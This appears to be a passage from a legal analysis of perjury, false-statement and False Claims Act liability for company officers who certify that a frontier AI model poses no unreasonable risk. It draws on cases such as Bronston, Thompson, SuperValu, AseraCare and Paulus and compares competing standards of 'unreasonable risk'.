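If an officer signs "In our judgment, this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" but does not believe it, she has made a false statement about her own opinion. If she signed under oath, she may also have committed perjury. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she did not believe the statement when she signed it.

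### The crimes of perjury and false statement

The general federal perjury law, section 1621 of Title 18 of the United States Code (*Chapter 79—Perjury*, 2024), punishes anyone who, under oath, willfully states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". A prosecutor has to show each of these elements, including that the speaker did not believe the statement. Courts also expect the statement to be untrue. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

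Another federal law, 28 U.S.C. 1746, lets a written declaration "under penalty of perjury" replace an oath. The signer has to date it and declare that it is true, and a lie in it is then punishable under section 1621, just like a lie on the witness stand. The substitution works only where federal law requires or allows a sworn statement, so adding the phrase to a company's blog post would not make a lie in it perjury.

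A third law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime, even without an oath, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement or conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device" in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is again five years. If a federal agency asked a developer for a risk assessment, an unsworn lie in the answer could bring the same sentence as a sworn one. A report that went only to California would normally fall outside this law.

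California's perjury law, *Penal Code section 118* (Public.Law), covers a person who states as true a material matter that she "knows to be false". The federal wording requires only that she not believe it is true. If an officer with no opinion about a model's safety swears that it is safe, the federal wording covers her because she doesn't believe her statement. But she doesn't know that it is false, so California relies on an additional provision to cover her.

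California judges instruct jurors on perjury using the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025). Under these instructions, a signed certificate becomes perjury only when the signer delivers it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true. The signer need not have known that the false information was material. If she later tried to correct the information, the jury may treat that as evidence that she did not mean to lie.

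### Lying about an opinion

The English jurist William Blackstone described perjury as swearing "wilfully, absolutely and falsely", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2014). The word "absolutely" might suggest that a hedged oath cannot be perjury. An ambulance driver tried a version of that argument before the California Court of Appeal in *People v. Dixon* (1950).

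Dixon's ambulance collided with a car. At two trials over the crash, he testified that he had not looked at the speedometer but would estimate his speed at 20 to 30 miles per hour. After the second trial, he signed an affidavit for the losing side, swearing that he had been going faster than 50 and that his testimony had been false. A jury convicted him on two counts of perjury and acquitted him on a third, which concerned the affidavit.

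On appeal, Dixon argued that he had only given an opinion, so evidence of the ambulance's real speed did not directly prove that he had lied. The court replied that under such a rule anyone could avoid committing perjury by saying "in my opinion", and it upheld the conviction. The car's driver had estimated the ambulance's speed at about 50, and Dixon's affidavit and his admissions to the police showed that he had not believed his own estimate.

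The phrase "in our judgment" would therefore not protect a lying officer. But her case would be harder to prosecute than Dixon's, because the other driver had seen the ambulance and no witness can see how much risk a model poses. Under California's jury instruction, jurors may now accept indirect evidence that a statement was false, but they can't rely on one witness alone. If a safety researcher testified that the officer had privately called the model dangerous, the prosecutor would still need other evidence, such as a message or a draft.

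It is also unclear whether the officer commits perjury if she disbelieves her statement but the model turns out to be safe. Under *Omnicare*, investors cannot recover for an opinion that the speaker disbelieved but that happens to be right. A prosecutor could argue that perjury is different, because "in our judgment" is a sworn claim and false if the officer made no such judgment. But the rule in *Dixon* was about swearing to a belief in a fact that the speaker knows does not exist, and Dixon's estimate was wrong as well as dishonest. A court might hesitate to extend that rule to an officer whose statement happened to be right.

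### True statements that mislead

Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. He was under oath at a 1966 hearing when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston answered that his company had once had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and more than $180,000 had passed through it.

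A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the answers might have been "shrewdly calculated to evade", but reasoned that section 1621 punishes people for stating what they do not believe, and Bronston had only implied something he did not believe. Burger thought the lawyer questioning Bronston should have noticed that he had not answered the question and asked again. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, a guide for federal prosecutors, says that the jury considers whether a witness believed the answer, not whether he meant to mislead.

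On this reasoning, an officer who swears that "two independent teams tested the model" has probably not committed federal perjury, even if one team found something alarming. The same goes for an officer who swears that "no test has shown that the model can design a pathogen" when nobody ran such a test.

The Court's reasoning suits a hearing better than a written attestation. A witness answers under pressure and may misunderstand the question, while a company's lawyers can spend weeks on a single sentence, and the regulator who receives the attestation may never get to ask a follow-up question. The Court noted that fraud law goes further in punishing misleading truths because the speaker usually "selects and arranges the representations". A prosecutor could quote that remark against a developer, but it would probably help more in a fraud case than in a perjury case, since the perjury statute,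 section 1621, uses the same words for testimony and written certificates.

Regulators can do a lot to prevent the problem by asking precise questions. The Court doubted that someone who had entered a store 50 times could truthfully answer "five" when asked how many times he had gone in. If a form asks how many evaluations found a dangerous capability and the correct number is nine, "two" is a false answer.

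The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) applied similar logic to a law against false statements meant to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's decisions on loans. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then $20,000, then $89,000. After the bank failed, he received a bill for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed it and told the agency's loan servicer that he had borrowed $110,000. The lower courts upheld his conviction because the statement was at least misleading.

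The Supreme Court unanimously held that a misleading statement does not violate the statute if it is true. The statute bans "false" statements, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, and false means not true. He gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. The doctor has misled the patient without saying anything false.

Thompson's conviction could still be upheld, because the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether his words were false in context. Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a girl who has eaten all 12 cookies on a plate. When her mother asks whether she ate them all, she says "I ate three". That is true, but in context she is claiming to have eaten only three, which is false. An officer who answers a regulator's question about evaluators' concerns by mentioning one minor concern out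 of several is in much the same position. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the lower court had little left to do except affirm Thompson's conviction.

In *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability*, the law firm Cadwalader expects the decision to affect similar criminal statutes. Section 1001 is an obvious candidate because its main ban covers "false, fictitious, or fraudulent" statements and does not mention misleading ones, although the section separately covers concealment.

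California's SB 53 bans statements that are "materially false or misleading". *Thompson* supports reading that wording to cover statements that are true but misleading, because the Court cited statutes that use both words as evidence that legislators know how to ban half-truths. A developer's lawyers could draft a risk statement that avoids perjury and still violates SB 53.

### Swearing to what nobody knows

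When critics said that SB 1047's perjury clause could send developers to prison for mistakes, Senator Wiener replied, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," as Brookings reported. Section 125 of California's Penal Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, complicates that answer because it treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true like one she knows to be false. Read literally, this is alarming for anyone who certifies an AI model, because nobody knows for certain that a frontier model's risk is acceptable.

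The leading decision on section 125 is the California Supreme Court's *People v. Von Tiedeman* from 1898. Carl Von Tiedeman was on trial over a forged deed. He claimed in his defense that a woman had tricked him by posing as the land's owner, Harriet Christy. A lawyer showed him a photograph and asked whether it was the same woman, and he answered, "Certainly." Prosecutors decided that the photograph showed someone else and charged him with perjury. The trial judge told the jury that a person cannot know something that isn't so, and that Von Tiedeman was therefore guilty if he had identified the wrong woman without qualification.

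The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It pointed out that the judge's rule would convict an honest witness who swore he had seen John Smith on Saturday night when it was really Sunday. To commit perjury under section 125, the speaker must be conscious that he does not know and must intend others to take his statement as true. It is not enough that he could have discovered his mistake with "a little diligence". But a witness who knows he is ignorant of the subject is guilty even if his statement happens to be true.

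Later courts have mostly followed this approach. In *People v. Nelson*, the California Court of Appeal read section 125 together with the requirement of willfulness. The California Supreme Court repeated the *Von Tiedeman* test in *People v. Hagen* (1998), a case about false tax returns.

The California Court of Appeal was stricter in *People v. Bass* (1959). Bass said that he had relied on what a prescription form stated and had not knowingly sworn to anything false. The court upheld his conviction, adding that he had at least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true, and that this might well be perjury. That remark is hard to reconcile with the treatise passage quoted in *Von Tiedeman*, under which even reckless disregard of the truth is not perjury if the witness does not think he is swearing falsely. But the trial court had already rejected Bass's claim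 of honesty, so the appeal court didn't need the remark to uphold the conviction.

Suppose an officer leaves out "in our judgment" and swears that "this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." If she knows she has seen no test results, section 125 could apply to her, as it could to a witness who confidently identifies a photograph of someone he has never met. If she studied the evidence and concluded that the risk was acceptable, she is not guilty under the jury instruction, which protects a defendant who actually believed her statement even if she was mistaken.

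A more typical officer thinks the risk is probably acceptable but realizes that the tests may have missed something. She believes the statement but is aware that she does not know it to be true. The wording of the test in *Von Tiedeman* could cover her, but the court was concerned with witnesses who know nothing about their subject. She could also point out that everyone understands "unreasonable risk" as an evaluation. A conviction seems unlikely, but a careful lawyer would still tell her to put "in our judgment" back, because section 125 covers only unqualified statements.

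The table shows how both perjury laws apply to the unqualified sentence if the officer signs under oath, the statement is material, and a court later finds it untrue.

| What the officer thinks when she signs | Federal perjury | California perjury |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is unreasonable | Yes | Yes |
| She has no view and knows that she has no basis for one | Yes, on the wording of section 1621 | Yes, through section 125 |
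| The risk is probably acceptable, but she isn't sure | Probably not | Probably not, though section 125's wording leaves some doubt |
| The risk is acceptable, after a careless look at the evidence | No | No |

Wiener's reply is still right, because an officer who swears that a model is safe without looking at the evidence has not made a good-faith mistake. Honest belief protects a developer less under SB 53, whose good-faith exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable. Since no California law now requires developers to swear to a model's safety, section 125 would matter mainly if the legislature revived the oath or if an officer signed a sworn declaration in a lawsuit.

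### Relying on a vague standard

An officer might privately think that a model's risk is unreasonable, sign anyway, and later argue that "unreasonable" is so vague that someone else could have judged the risk reasonable. Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, tried a similar defense.

The False Claims Act is a civil law against knowingly submitting false claims for government money. Medicare and Medicaid, two public health insurance programs, often limit what they pay for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. According to whistleblowers, two pharmacy chains for years reported their full retail prices while offering customers discounts. There was evidence that the chains thought the discounted prices were the usual ones.

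The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit nonetheless ruled for the chains. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act’s Knowledge Requirement* explains that the court thought the chains could not have acted knowingly because their reading of the rule was "objectively reasonable" and no authoritative guidance had warned them away from it. On that view, what the chains actually believed was irrelevant.

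In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that what matters is what the defendant thought when submitting the claim. If the pharmacy chains in that case believed their claims were false, they could not defend themselves by arguing that another company might have made an honest mistake about the same phrase.

Justice Clarence Thomas compared the phrase to a road sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver with no other information might not know what speed is too fast. But suppose a police officer had told him earlier that day that anything over 50 miles per hour was unreasonable, and he could see the cars around him going 48 (quoted in BenefitsPRO, *Whistleblower attorneys hail high court ruling in drug reimbursement case*, 2023). If the same officer stopped him for speeding, he could hardly get out of the ticket by arguing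 that somebody else might have thought the sign allowed 80 (quoted in The Employment Law Group, *No Easy Out for FCA Defendants After Justices' Ruling*).

A developer could learn what "no unreasonable risk" means from a regulator's letter or its own lawyers, but under SB 53 the best evidence will often be its own frontier AI framework, which sets the thresholds. Suppose a framework says a model is too dangerous to release if it gives novices substantial help in making a weapon. An officer who believes the new model does this cannot sign the certification and then defend herself with a looser definition her lawyers thought of a year later.

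*SuperValu* is a limited precedent for AI. It was about the defendant's state of mind, and a judge had already found separately that SuperValu's reported prices were false. A price is either right or wrong once a court decides what "usual and customary" means, but the same isn't true of a judgment that a risk is "unreasonable". The decision would apply directly only where government money is involved, for example if a developer certified a model's safety to be paid under a federal contract. But the Court relied on the traditional law of fraud, so its reasoning may well influence other cases.

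The whistleblowers also found that proving dishonesty was not enough. In March 2025, a federal jury decided that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but had caused the government no damages, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Jury Verdict in SuperValu Case Shows Risks to Defendants*. A judge later refused a new trial, Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025) reported. Someone who sued over a dishonest AI certification could have the same problem if no catastrophe had followed, although SB 53's penalties do not depend on proof of damage.

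### Proving what the officer thought

The SuperValu case shows the kind of evidence that can prove disbelief. According to JD Supra's *SuperValu*, the whistleblowers argued that others had told the company what the phrase meant, that the company had believed them, and that it had tried to hide its discounted prices from regulators. In an AI case, a prosecutor might look for an outside evaluator's warning, a chat message from the officer agreeing with it, and a decision to keep the warning out of the report.

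The officer's own words would be the best evidence of what she believed. Someone else's estimate is weaker evidence, even if it is alarming. Suppose the safety team puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 when the company's limit is 1 in 10,000. If the officer never saw the estimate, it isn't evidence of her belief. If she did see it, she may have thought it was too pessimistic, but she would have to explain why, and the explanation would be more convincing if she had written it down before signing.

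Later statements can also be evidence of what someone believed earlier. Dixon's affidavit proved that he had been lying months before. If an officer signed in March, a June message saying "we all knew in March that it wasn't safe" would be evidence that she had lied, but a message saying that a new test had changed her mind would not.

If the officer swears to two material statements that cannot both be true, section 1623 of the federal perjury chapter does not require prosecutors to prove which one was false. She can still defend herself by showing that she believed each statement when she made it, which would be a strong defense if her opinion of a model had changed with the evidence. The section covers only court and grand jury proceedings, so it would not apply to a contradiction between two regulatory filings.

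Leaders of AI companies, unusually, often warn the public about the technology they are building. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. If an officer signed a warning like this and later certified that a model was safe, a prosecutor could cite the warning as evidence that the officer did not believe the certification.

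Most such warnings would be weak evidence of disbelief, because they are about AI in general or systems that do not exist yet. A chief executive can consistently think that a future superhuman AI might kill everyone and that this year's coding assistant won't. He might also think a risk is worth taking because a less careful competitor would otherwise take it, which is a debatable view of what is reasonable but not a lie. A warning would be much stronger evidence if the signer made it around the same time about the same model. An officer who told an interviewer in April that "we don't know how to control what we're releasing this spring" would have trouble defending a certification she signed that month.

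### Whose belief counts

Perjury is a personal crime, so only the signer's belief matters. If the chief executive thinks a model is dangerous but the technology officer believes it is safe, the technology officer can sign the statement without perjuring herself.

The chief executive may still be guilty of a crime even if the technology officer was honest. Federal law punishes a person who willfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if he did it himself. A chief executive who hid the bad test results so that an honest colleague would swear to the model's safety could be guilty under that rule. Section 1622, which punishes anyone who procures another person to commit perjury, would not apply because the honest colleague would not have committed perjury.

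A company's beliefs are harder to determine. Lawyers usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, but they disagree about whether several employees' knowledge can be added together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court let a jury combine employees' knowledge. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another, the bank counted as knowing both.

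Another appeals court refused to do the same in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), where a contractor had certified that it had no conflicts of interest. The court threw out a False Claims Act verdict against the company because the trial judge had let jurors combine what different employees knew to find that the company acted knowingly, even if no employee knew the certifications were false.

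The contractor's case is closer to an AI certification. Suppose one team knows a model can find a dangerous flaw in power-grid software, and another knows the model's safeguards fail in Portuguese. Neither team knows what the other knows, and the officer knows neither fact. Together the facts might show that the risk is unreasonable, but nobody at the company has reached that conclusion. It would be odd to say the company lied, although it may well have been careless.

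Readers would probably take "our judgment" in the specimen sentence to mean the judgment of the people responsible for deciding on release, so one researcher's disagreement would not make the sentence false. But suppose the company's safety committee voted five to two that the risk was unreasonable, and the officer sincerely disagreed and signed anyway. She believes what she wrote about the model, but she may have misstated whose judgment it was. If she is overruling the committee, "in my judgment" would be more accurate.

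### Choosing not to find out

An officer who expects bad news might avoid hearing it, which the law calls deliberate ignorance or wilful blindness. In *SuperValu*, the Court described this as being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check. While forgetting to open an attachment is careless, an officer who tells the safety team to hold its final results until she has signed is wilfully blind, and under the False Claims Act she would be treated as if she had known.

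The Act also covers recklessness, which the Court describes as being conscious of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a claim is false and submitting it anyway. The word "unjustifiable" matters a great deal for frontier AI because any thoughtful officer knows that a safety judgment could be wrong. She has a good argument that the risk of error was justified if she had the model tested, read the results and stated her doubts, but not if she signed only to meet the deadline.

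Connecticut's recently enacted S.B. 5 makes it harder for officers to remain unaware of risks reported inside their companies. According to Pao and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of all anonymized internal reports of catastrophic risk. They warn that if a catastrophe caused a company's shares to fall, investors could use these summaries to allege that the company had known its public statements about risk were false. A prosecutor or attorney general could also use them to allege that an officer who had signed a certification knew it was false.

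The requirement makes it harder for the officer to claim that nobody told her, and it brings together warnings that might otherwise have stayed with separate teams. Receiving those warnings does not prove that she agreed with them. A report that 12 employees are worried gives her reason to investigate. If she does, and records why she disagrees, she has better evidence of honest belief than an officer who never received a report.

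How much the officers know will depend heavily on who writes the summary they read. If an employee reports that the model gave a tester working instructions for growing anthrax, and the writer reduces this to "some staff raised questions about biology evaluations," the officers may honestly not know what happened.

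## Deciding whether an uncertain judgment can be objectively wrong

An officer who believes what she certifies has not lied, but she may still have made a judgment that the evidence did not allow. Courts have had to decide whether an honest judgment about an uncertain future can be false. The most useful cases are about doctors, and the closest to an AI certification involves predictions that a patient will soon die.

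### Predicting death within six months

Medicare pays for hospice care, which relieves the symptoms of dying patients instead of trying to cure them. Before it pays, the patient's own doctor (if she has one) and the hospice's medical director must certify that she is terminally ill, meaning she probably has six months or less to live. They base the certificate on their "clinical judgment" and must include supporting medical records. A patient who lives longer can stay in hospice as long as a doctor keeps recertifying her. The agency that runs Medicare has acknowledged that predicting life expectancy "is not an exact science".

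AseraCare ran about 60 hospices in 19 states and got about 95% of its revenue from Medicare. Three former employees sued it under the False Claims Act, and the government took over the case. According to Judge Julie Carnes (2019) in *United States v. Aseracare, Inc*, the government identified about 2,180 patients for whom AseraCare had billed Medicare for at least a year without a break, and took a sample of 223. Its expert, Dr. Solomon Liao, read their records and concluded that 123 of them had not been eligible.

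Nobody alleged that AseraCare had forged or hidden records, and everyone agreed that the patients had serious illnesses. The experts read the same files differently. Liao checked each patient against published guidelines for particular diseases, while AseraCare's experts considered the patient's condition as a whole. One patient, Elsin K., was under AseraCare's care for over a year and died in one of its facilities. Liao thought her records showed a chronically ill woman who was "overall rather stable, if not improving", while AseraCare's expert saw a steady physical and mental decline.

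Liao also changed his mind about some of the patients during the case. He testified that his old and new opinions were both accurate to a reasonable degree of certainty, because he "was not the same physician in 2013" as he had been in 2010. He never said that no reasonable doctor could have disagreed with him.

After an eight-week trial on falsity alone, the jury found that AseraCare had submitted false claims for 104 of the 123 patients. The trial judge then decided that her jury instructions had been wrong, because she had not told the jurors that a difference of opinion between doctors is not enough to prove a claim false. She ordered a new trial, but then ended the case in AseraCare's favor without holding one.

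The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit agreed with her about the law. Carnes wrote that a "properly formed and sincerely held clinical judgment is not untrue" just because another doctor later disagrees. The government has to show an objective falsehood. It can do this by showing that the doctor didn't read the records, didn't believe the prognosis, or relied on information that the doctor knew or should have known was wrong. It can also show that no reasonable doctor could have reached that prognosis from those records.

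The appeals court still gave the government another chance, because the government had evidence of this kind. A former clinical director testified that she typically handed the certifying doctor a stack of papers to sign, with no clinical information. The trial judge had refused to treat such testimony as evidence of falsity, and the appeals court told her to reconsider the case using all the evidence.

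An AI officer who signs a certification without reading the test results would be in the same position as that doctor. If nobody at the company had exercised any judgment, her statement that "in our judgment" the risk is acceptable would be false under *AseraCare*, and the government would not need to prove anything about how dangerous the model was.

### The opposite answer from another court

Six months later, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided a nearly identical case. Four former employees had sued Care Alternatives, a hospice company in New Jersey. Their expert, Dr. Jayes, examined the records of 47 patients and concluded that the records did not support certification for 35% of the periods he reviewed. The company's expert thought that a doctor could reasonably have certified every one of them. The trial judge ruled for the company because a "mere difference of opinion"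 could not prove that a certification was false.

Judge Greenaway (2020), in *Victoria Druding v. Care Alternatives*, reversed that ruling for two reasons. First, Medicare requires both a doctor's certification of the patient and accompanying records that support the prognosis. A claim that fails either requirement is false, even if the doctor was sincere, and an expert who says the records do not support the prognosis is giving evidence about the second requirement. Second, Greenaway thought the trial judge had confused falsity with scienter. Under the False Claims Act, a hospice that makes an honest mistake escapes liability because it did not know its claim was false, so a court does not have to treat the claim as true to protect the hospice.

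The court decided only that expert disagreement was enough to put the question of falsity to a jury. The jury could still side with the hospice, and the former employees also had to prove the other elements of their claim.

The case might not have come out differently in the Eleventh Circuit. According to Greenaway, Jayes believed that any reasonable doctor would have agreed with him, and showing that is one way to prove objective falsehood under *AseraCare*. But the hospice's lawyers, Jordan, Popp and colleagues (2020), told the Supreme Court in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that Jayes had testified that reasonable doctors could differ with him. If they were right, the two courts do disagree about how to treat an ordinary conflict between experts.

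### When the judgment is really a measurement

Some professional opinions try to measure something. Richard Paulus, a cardiologist in Kentucky, billed Medicare more than anyone else in the country for angiograms, X-rays that doctors use to estimate how blocked an artery is. At 70% blockage, a doctor can insert a stent, a small mesh tube that props the artery open, without doing more tests. Prosecutors said Paulus recorded severe blockages he did not see so that he could bill for stents. One of their experts reviewed 62 angiograms for which Paulus had recorded at least 70% blockage and estimated the blockage at 40% or less in all of them.

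A jury convicted Paulus, but the trial judge acquitted him, reasoning that reading an angiogram is a subjective opinion that nobody can prove or disprove. The government's own experts accepted that two cardiologists reading the same angiogram would generally differ by 10 to 20 percentage points, and Paulus cited studies that found much larger gaps.

In June 2018, the Sixth Circuit reinstated the verdict. It held that the degree of blockage is "a fact capable of proof or disproof" and that imprecise measurement does not turn a fact into an opinion. Three days later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2018) sent the decision to another appeals court to support its argument that a statement of medical analysis can be false. The Sixth Circuit vacated Paulus's conviction two years later because he had not received evidence that might have helped him, according to Justia's *United States v. Paulus*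 (2020). That ruling concerned the fairness of his trial and did not change the court's earlier reasoning about falsity.

An AI risk report contains many statements like Paulus's readings. For example, whether a model can guide a novice through growing a virus is a question of fact, even if different testers get different answers. A developer that saw its model succeed but wrote that it failed could not defend itself by saying that capability testing is inexact.

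The probability of a catastrophe is harder to classify. An artery has a definite width however well anyone measures it, but it is less clear that a model has a single true annual probability of contributing to a catastrophe that all well-informed experts should agree on. Whether a given probability is acceptable is even less like a measurement.

Even so, the court in *Paulus* noted that an opinion can be fraudulent when the speaker knows facts that are fundamentally incompatible with it. It borrowed the example of someone who sells a bond as "a good investment" while knowing that the issuer has missed its interest payments for years and is now in receivership. An officer would do something similar if she called a model's risk acceptable because of its safeguards while knowing that thieves had copied the model and removed the safeguards from their copy.

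### Which approach suits AI

The best argument for the Eleventh Circuit's rule is that anyone willing to pay can always get a second opinion. If a jury can call a judgment false merely because the other expert was more persuasive, then anyone who makes hard predictions for a living is at risk. By the same reasoning, Liao's own earlier opinions were false, because he later reversed them. The penalties are also severe. Jordan and colleagues pointed out that a hospice faces triple damages plus more than $23,000 for each false claim, although Medicare's administrators had told doctors in 2003 that there was "no risk" in certifying patients they believed to be terminally ill.

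But a company with careless procedures can usually find an expert afterward who will call the result defensible. When the government warned of this in *AseraCare*, Carnes replied, "That may well be," but thought Congress or Medicare's administrators should fix it by writing stricter criteria. The Third Circuit's approach catches more of these companies while still letting honest ones argue that they did not know their statements were false.

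A developer could not use that defense under California's SB 53, which does not require proof of knowledge. If a California court followed the Third Circuit, a developer might have to fall back on the law's good-faith exception whenever the state could find a credible expert who disagreed with the developer.

The wording of the legal duty also matters. Medicare makes payment depend on a doctor's judgment, which is a large part of why the Eleventh Circuit deferred to that judgment. The FRONTIER Act would similarly ask outside verifiers for their "professional judgment". But SB 1047 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the developer thought, so a sworn statement of compliance would have been easier to attack as objectively wrong.

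The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement. It declined to hear the Care Alternatives case, according to Troutman Pepper's *A Difference of Opinion Remains* (2021). By then the Ninth Circuit had also rejected the objective-falsehood requirement, in a case about whether patients needed to be hospitalized. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which favors the requirement, found that most courts to reach the issue since the *SuperValu* decision on knowledge have kept it. The main exception is the Seventh Circuit, which ruled against the drug company Eli Lilly in 2025 in a case brought by the whistleblower Streck. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too in May 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2026), although Lilly's petition had raised other questions.

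Many of the recent decisions are about how companies interpreted drug-pricing rules, so they are weaker guides to whether a prediction can be objectively wrong. Once a court has decided what a pricing rule means, there is one right answer, but two careful doctors can reach different prognoses without either being wrong, as a government witness conceded in *AseraCare*.

The split may also be narrower than it looks. Wilson argues in *“Objective Falsity” in Healthcare Fraud and Abuse* that the courts largely agree on whether a medical opinion can be untrue. Both appeals courts in the hospice cases accept that an opinion is false if the doctor did not hold it, and both treat *Paulus* as consistent with their view. They differ when the only evidence is that another qualified person disagrees, which is likely to be common in AI. *Can Anyone Say What’s False Anymore?*, an article from the law firm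 Wiley, warns that the uncertainty extends beyond health care to other certifications that involve judgment.

### What a catastrophe or a quiet year can prove

Outcomes alone can't settle these disputes, because even excellent doctors will be wrong about some patients. The government came close to judging by outcomes when it drew its sample from patients who had been in hospice for at least a year, the ones most likely to have outlived their prognosis. AseraCare admitted around 10,000 people a year, so some would have outlived their prognosis even if all the doctors were excellent.

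Hospice doctors make enough predictions for someone to check their record. If a doctor certified 500 patients for hospice and 450 were alive two years later, something would be wrong with her method. An AI developer releases a few major models a year and predicts an event that may never have happened before, so its record is much weaker evidence about its method.

One expert might think a model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, while another thinks the chance is 5%. We can measure how strongly an outcome favors the first expert over the second by dividing the outcome's probability under the first estimate by its probability under the second.

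| Outcome | Probability if the annual risk is 0.1% | Probability if the annual risk is 5% | What the outcome favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 99.9% | 95% | The lower estimate, by about 1.05 to 1 |
| Ten quiet years | 99.0% | 59.9% | The lower estimate, by about 1.65 to 1 |
| A catastrophe in a given year | 0.1% | 5% | The higher estimate, by 50 to 1 |

Someone who began with no preference between the experts would be about 51% confident in the lower estimate after one quiet year and about 62% confident after ten. They would need roughly 60 quiet years to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1. This assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, but developers usually replace their models long before ten years pass. A company that defends its certification by saying "nothing has gone wrong so far" is therefore offering very little evidence.

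A catastrophe is much stronger evidence, and would leave the same undecided person about 98% confident in the higher estimate. But a court should not start out undecided if there was good evidence before the release. If that evidence had favored the lower estimate by 99 to 1, the lower estimate would still be about twice as likely as the higher one after the catastrophe.

Even if the catastrophe convinces everyone that the true risk was 5%, the officer's judgment may still have been supported when she made it, because she did not have the catastrophe as evidence. Under *AseraCare*, the government would have to show that no reasonable expert could have reached her conclusion from what was available on the day she signed. The investigation after a disaster may well turn up proof of that, such as a test result she ignored, but that proof would be just as strong if the disaster had never happened.

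### What "unreasonable" could mean

So far the dispute has been about how large the risk is. The officer also has to compare the risk with a standard, and "no unreasonable risk" does not specify which one. At least three standards are possible, and the same model can meet one but fail another.

The first comes from the law of negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting harm. On this approach, a risk is unreasonable if the developer could have reduced it for less than the expected harm avoided. A large remaining risk can still be reasonable if any further reduction would cost more than the expected harm avoided.

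A regulator or company could instead set a fixed limit on risk. For example, aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. AI developers usually base the thresholds in their frameworks on what a model can do, and rarely set a maximum probability of disaster.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, outside verifiers would apply a third test. They would judge whether mitigation is sufficient to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

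Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, so its expected harm is $10 million a year. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve the risk, avoiding $5 million of expected harm a year. The model's expected benefits are $2 billion a year with or without the safeguard, and the company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year.

| Test | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
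|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Fails, because $4 million would have avoided $5 million of expected harm | Passes, if no other precaution is worth its cost |
| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 | Fails | Fails, because the risk is still 1 in 2,000 |
| Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Passes, by $2 billion to $10 million | Passes, by $2 billion to $5 million |

An officer could therefore certify the unprotected model under the FRONTIER Act's test even though her company had skipped a safeguard that was worth its cost. The bill's other requirements might still address this omission, but comparing total benefits with total risk does not.

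The benefits test can also be the strictest of the three. If the probability is still 1 in 1,000 but the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, counting each life as $10 million, which is close to the figure federal agencies use. The model then fails the test by a wide margin. Two people who agree about the probability can reach opposite conclusions because one is thinking of a cyberattack and the other of a pandemic. The bill's definition also does not specify whose benefits count, so a developer could try to offset a danger to the general public with gains to its own customers.

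If the law defines the standard, the officer has less room to choose one. Carnes describes *Polukoff*, a 2018 Tenth Circuit case about a cardiologist who had certified heart procedures as "reasonable and necessary". The court held that such a certification is false if the procedure was not reasonable and necessary under the government's definition. A verifier who used some other test to sign off on a model under the FRONTIER Act could expect a court to hold the certification false if the model did not meet the legal standard.

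The bill would punish even some honest errors by verifiers. If the Commerce Department found that models a verifier had approved failed the benefits test, it would have to revoke the verifier's license, without anyone having to prove that the verifier lied or was careless. The verifier could keep its license only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the models failed because the developer didn't make the fix. Outcomes are a poor guide to small probabilities, so the department would need better evidence than whether a catastrophe had occurred.

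### How widely experts disagree

Surveys of experts on AI catastrophe have produced estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. In one of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. About 1,300 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to about 16%.

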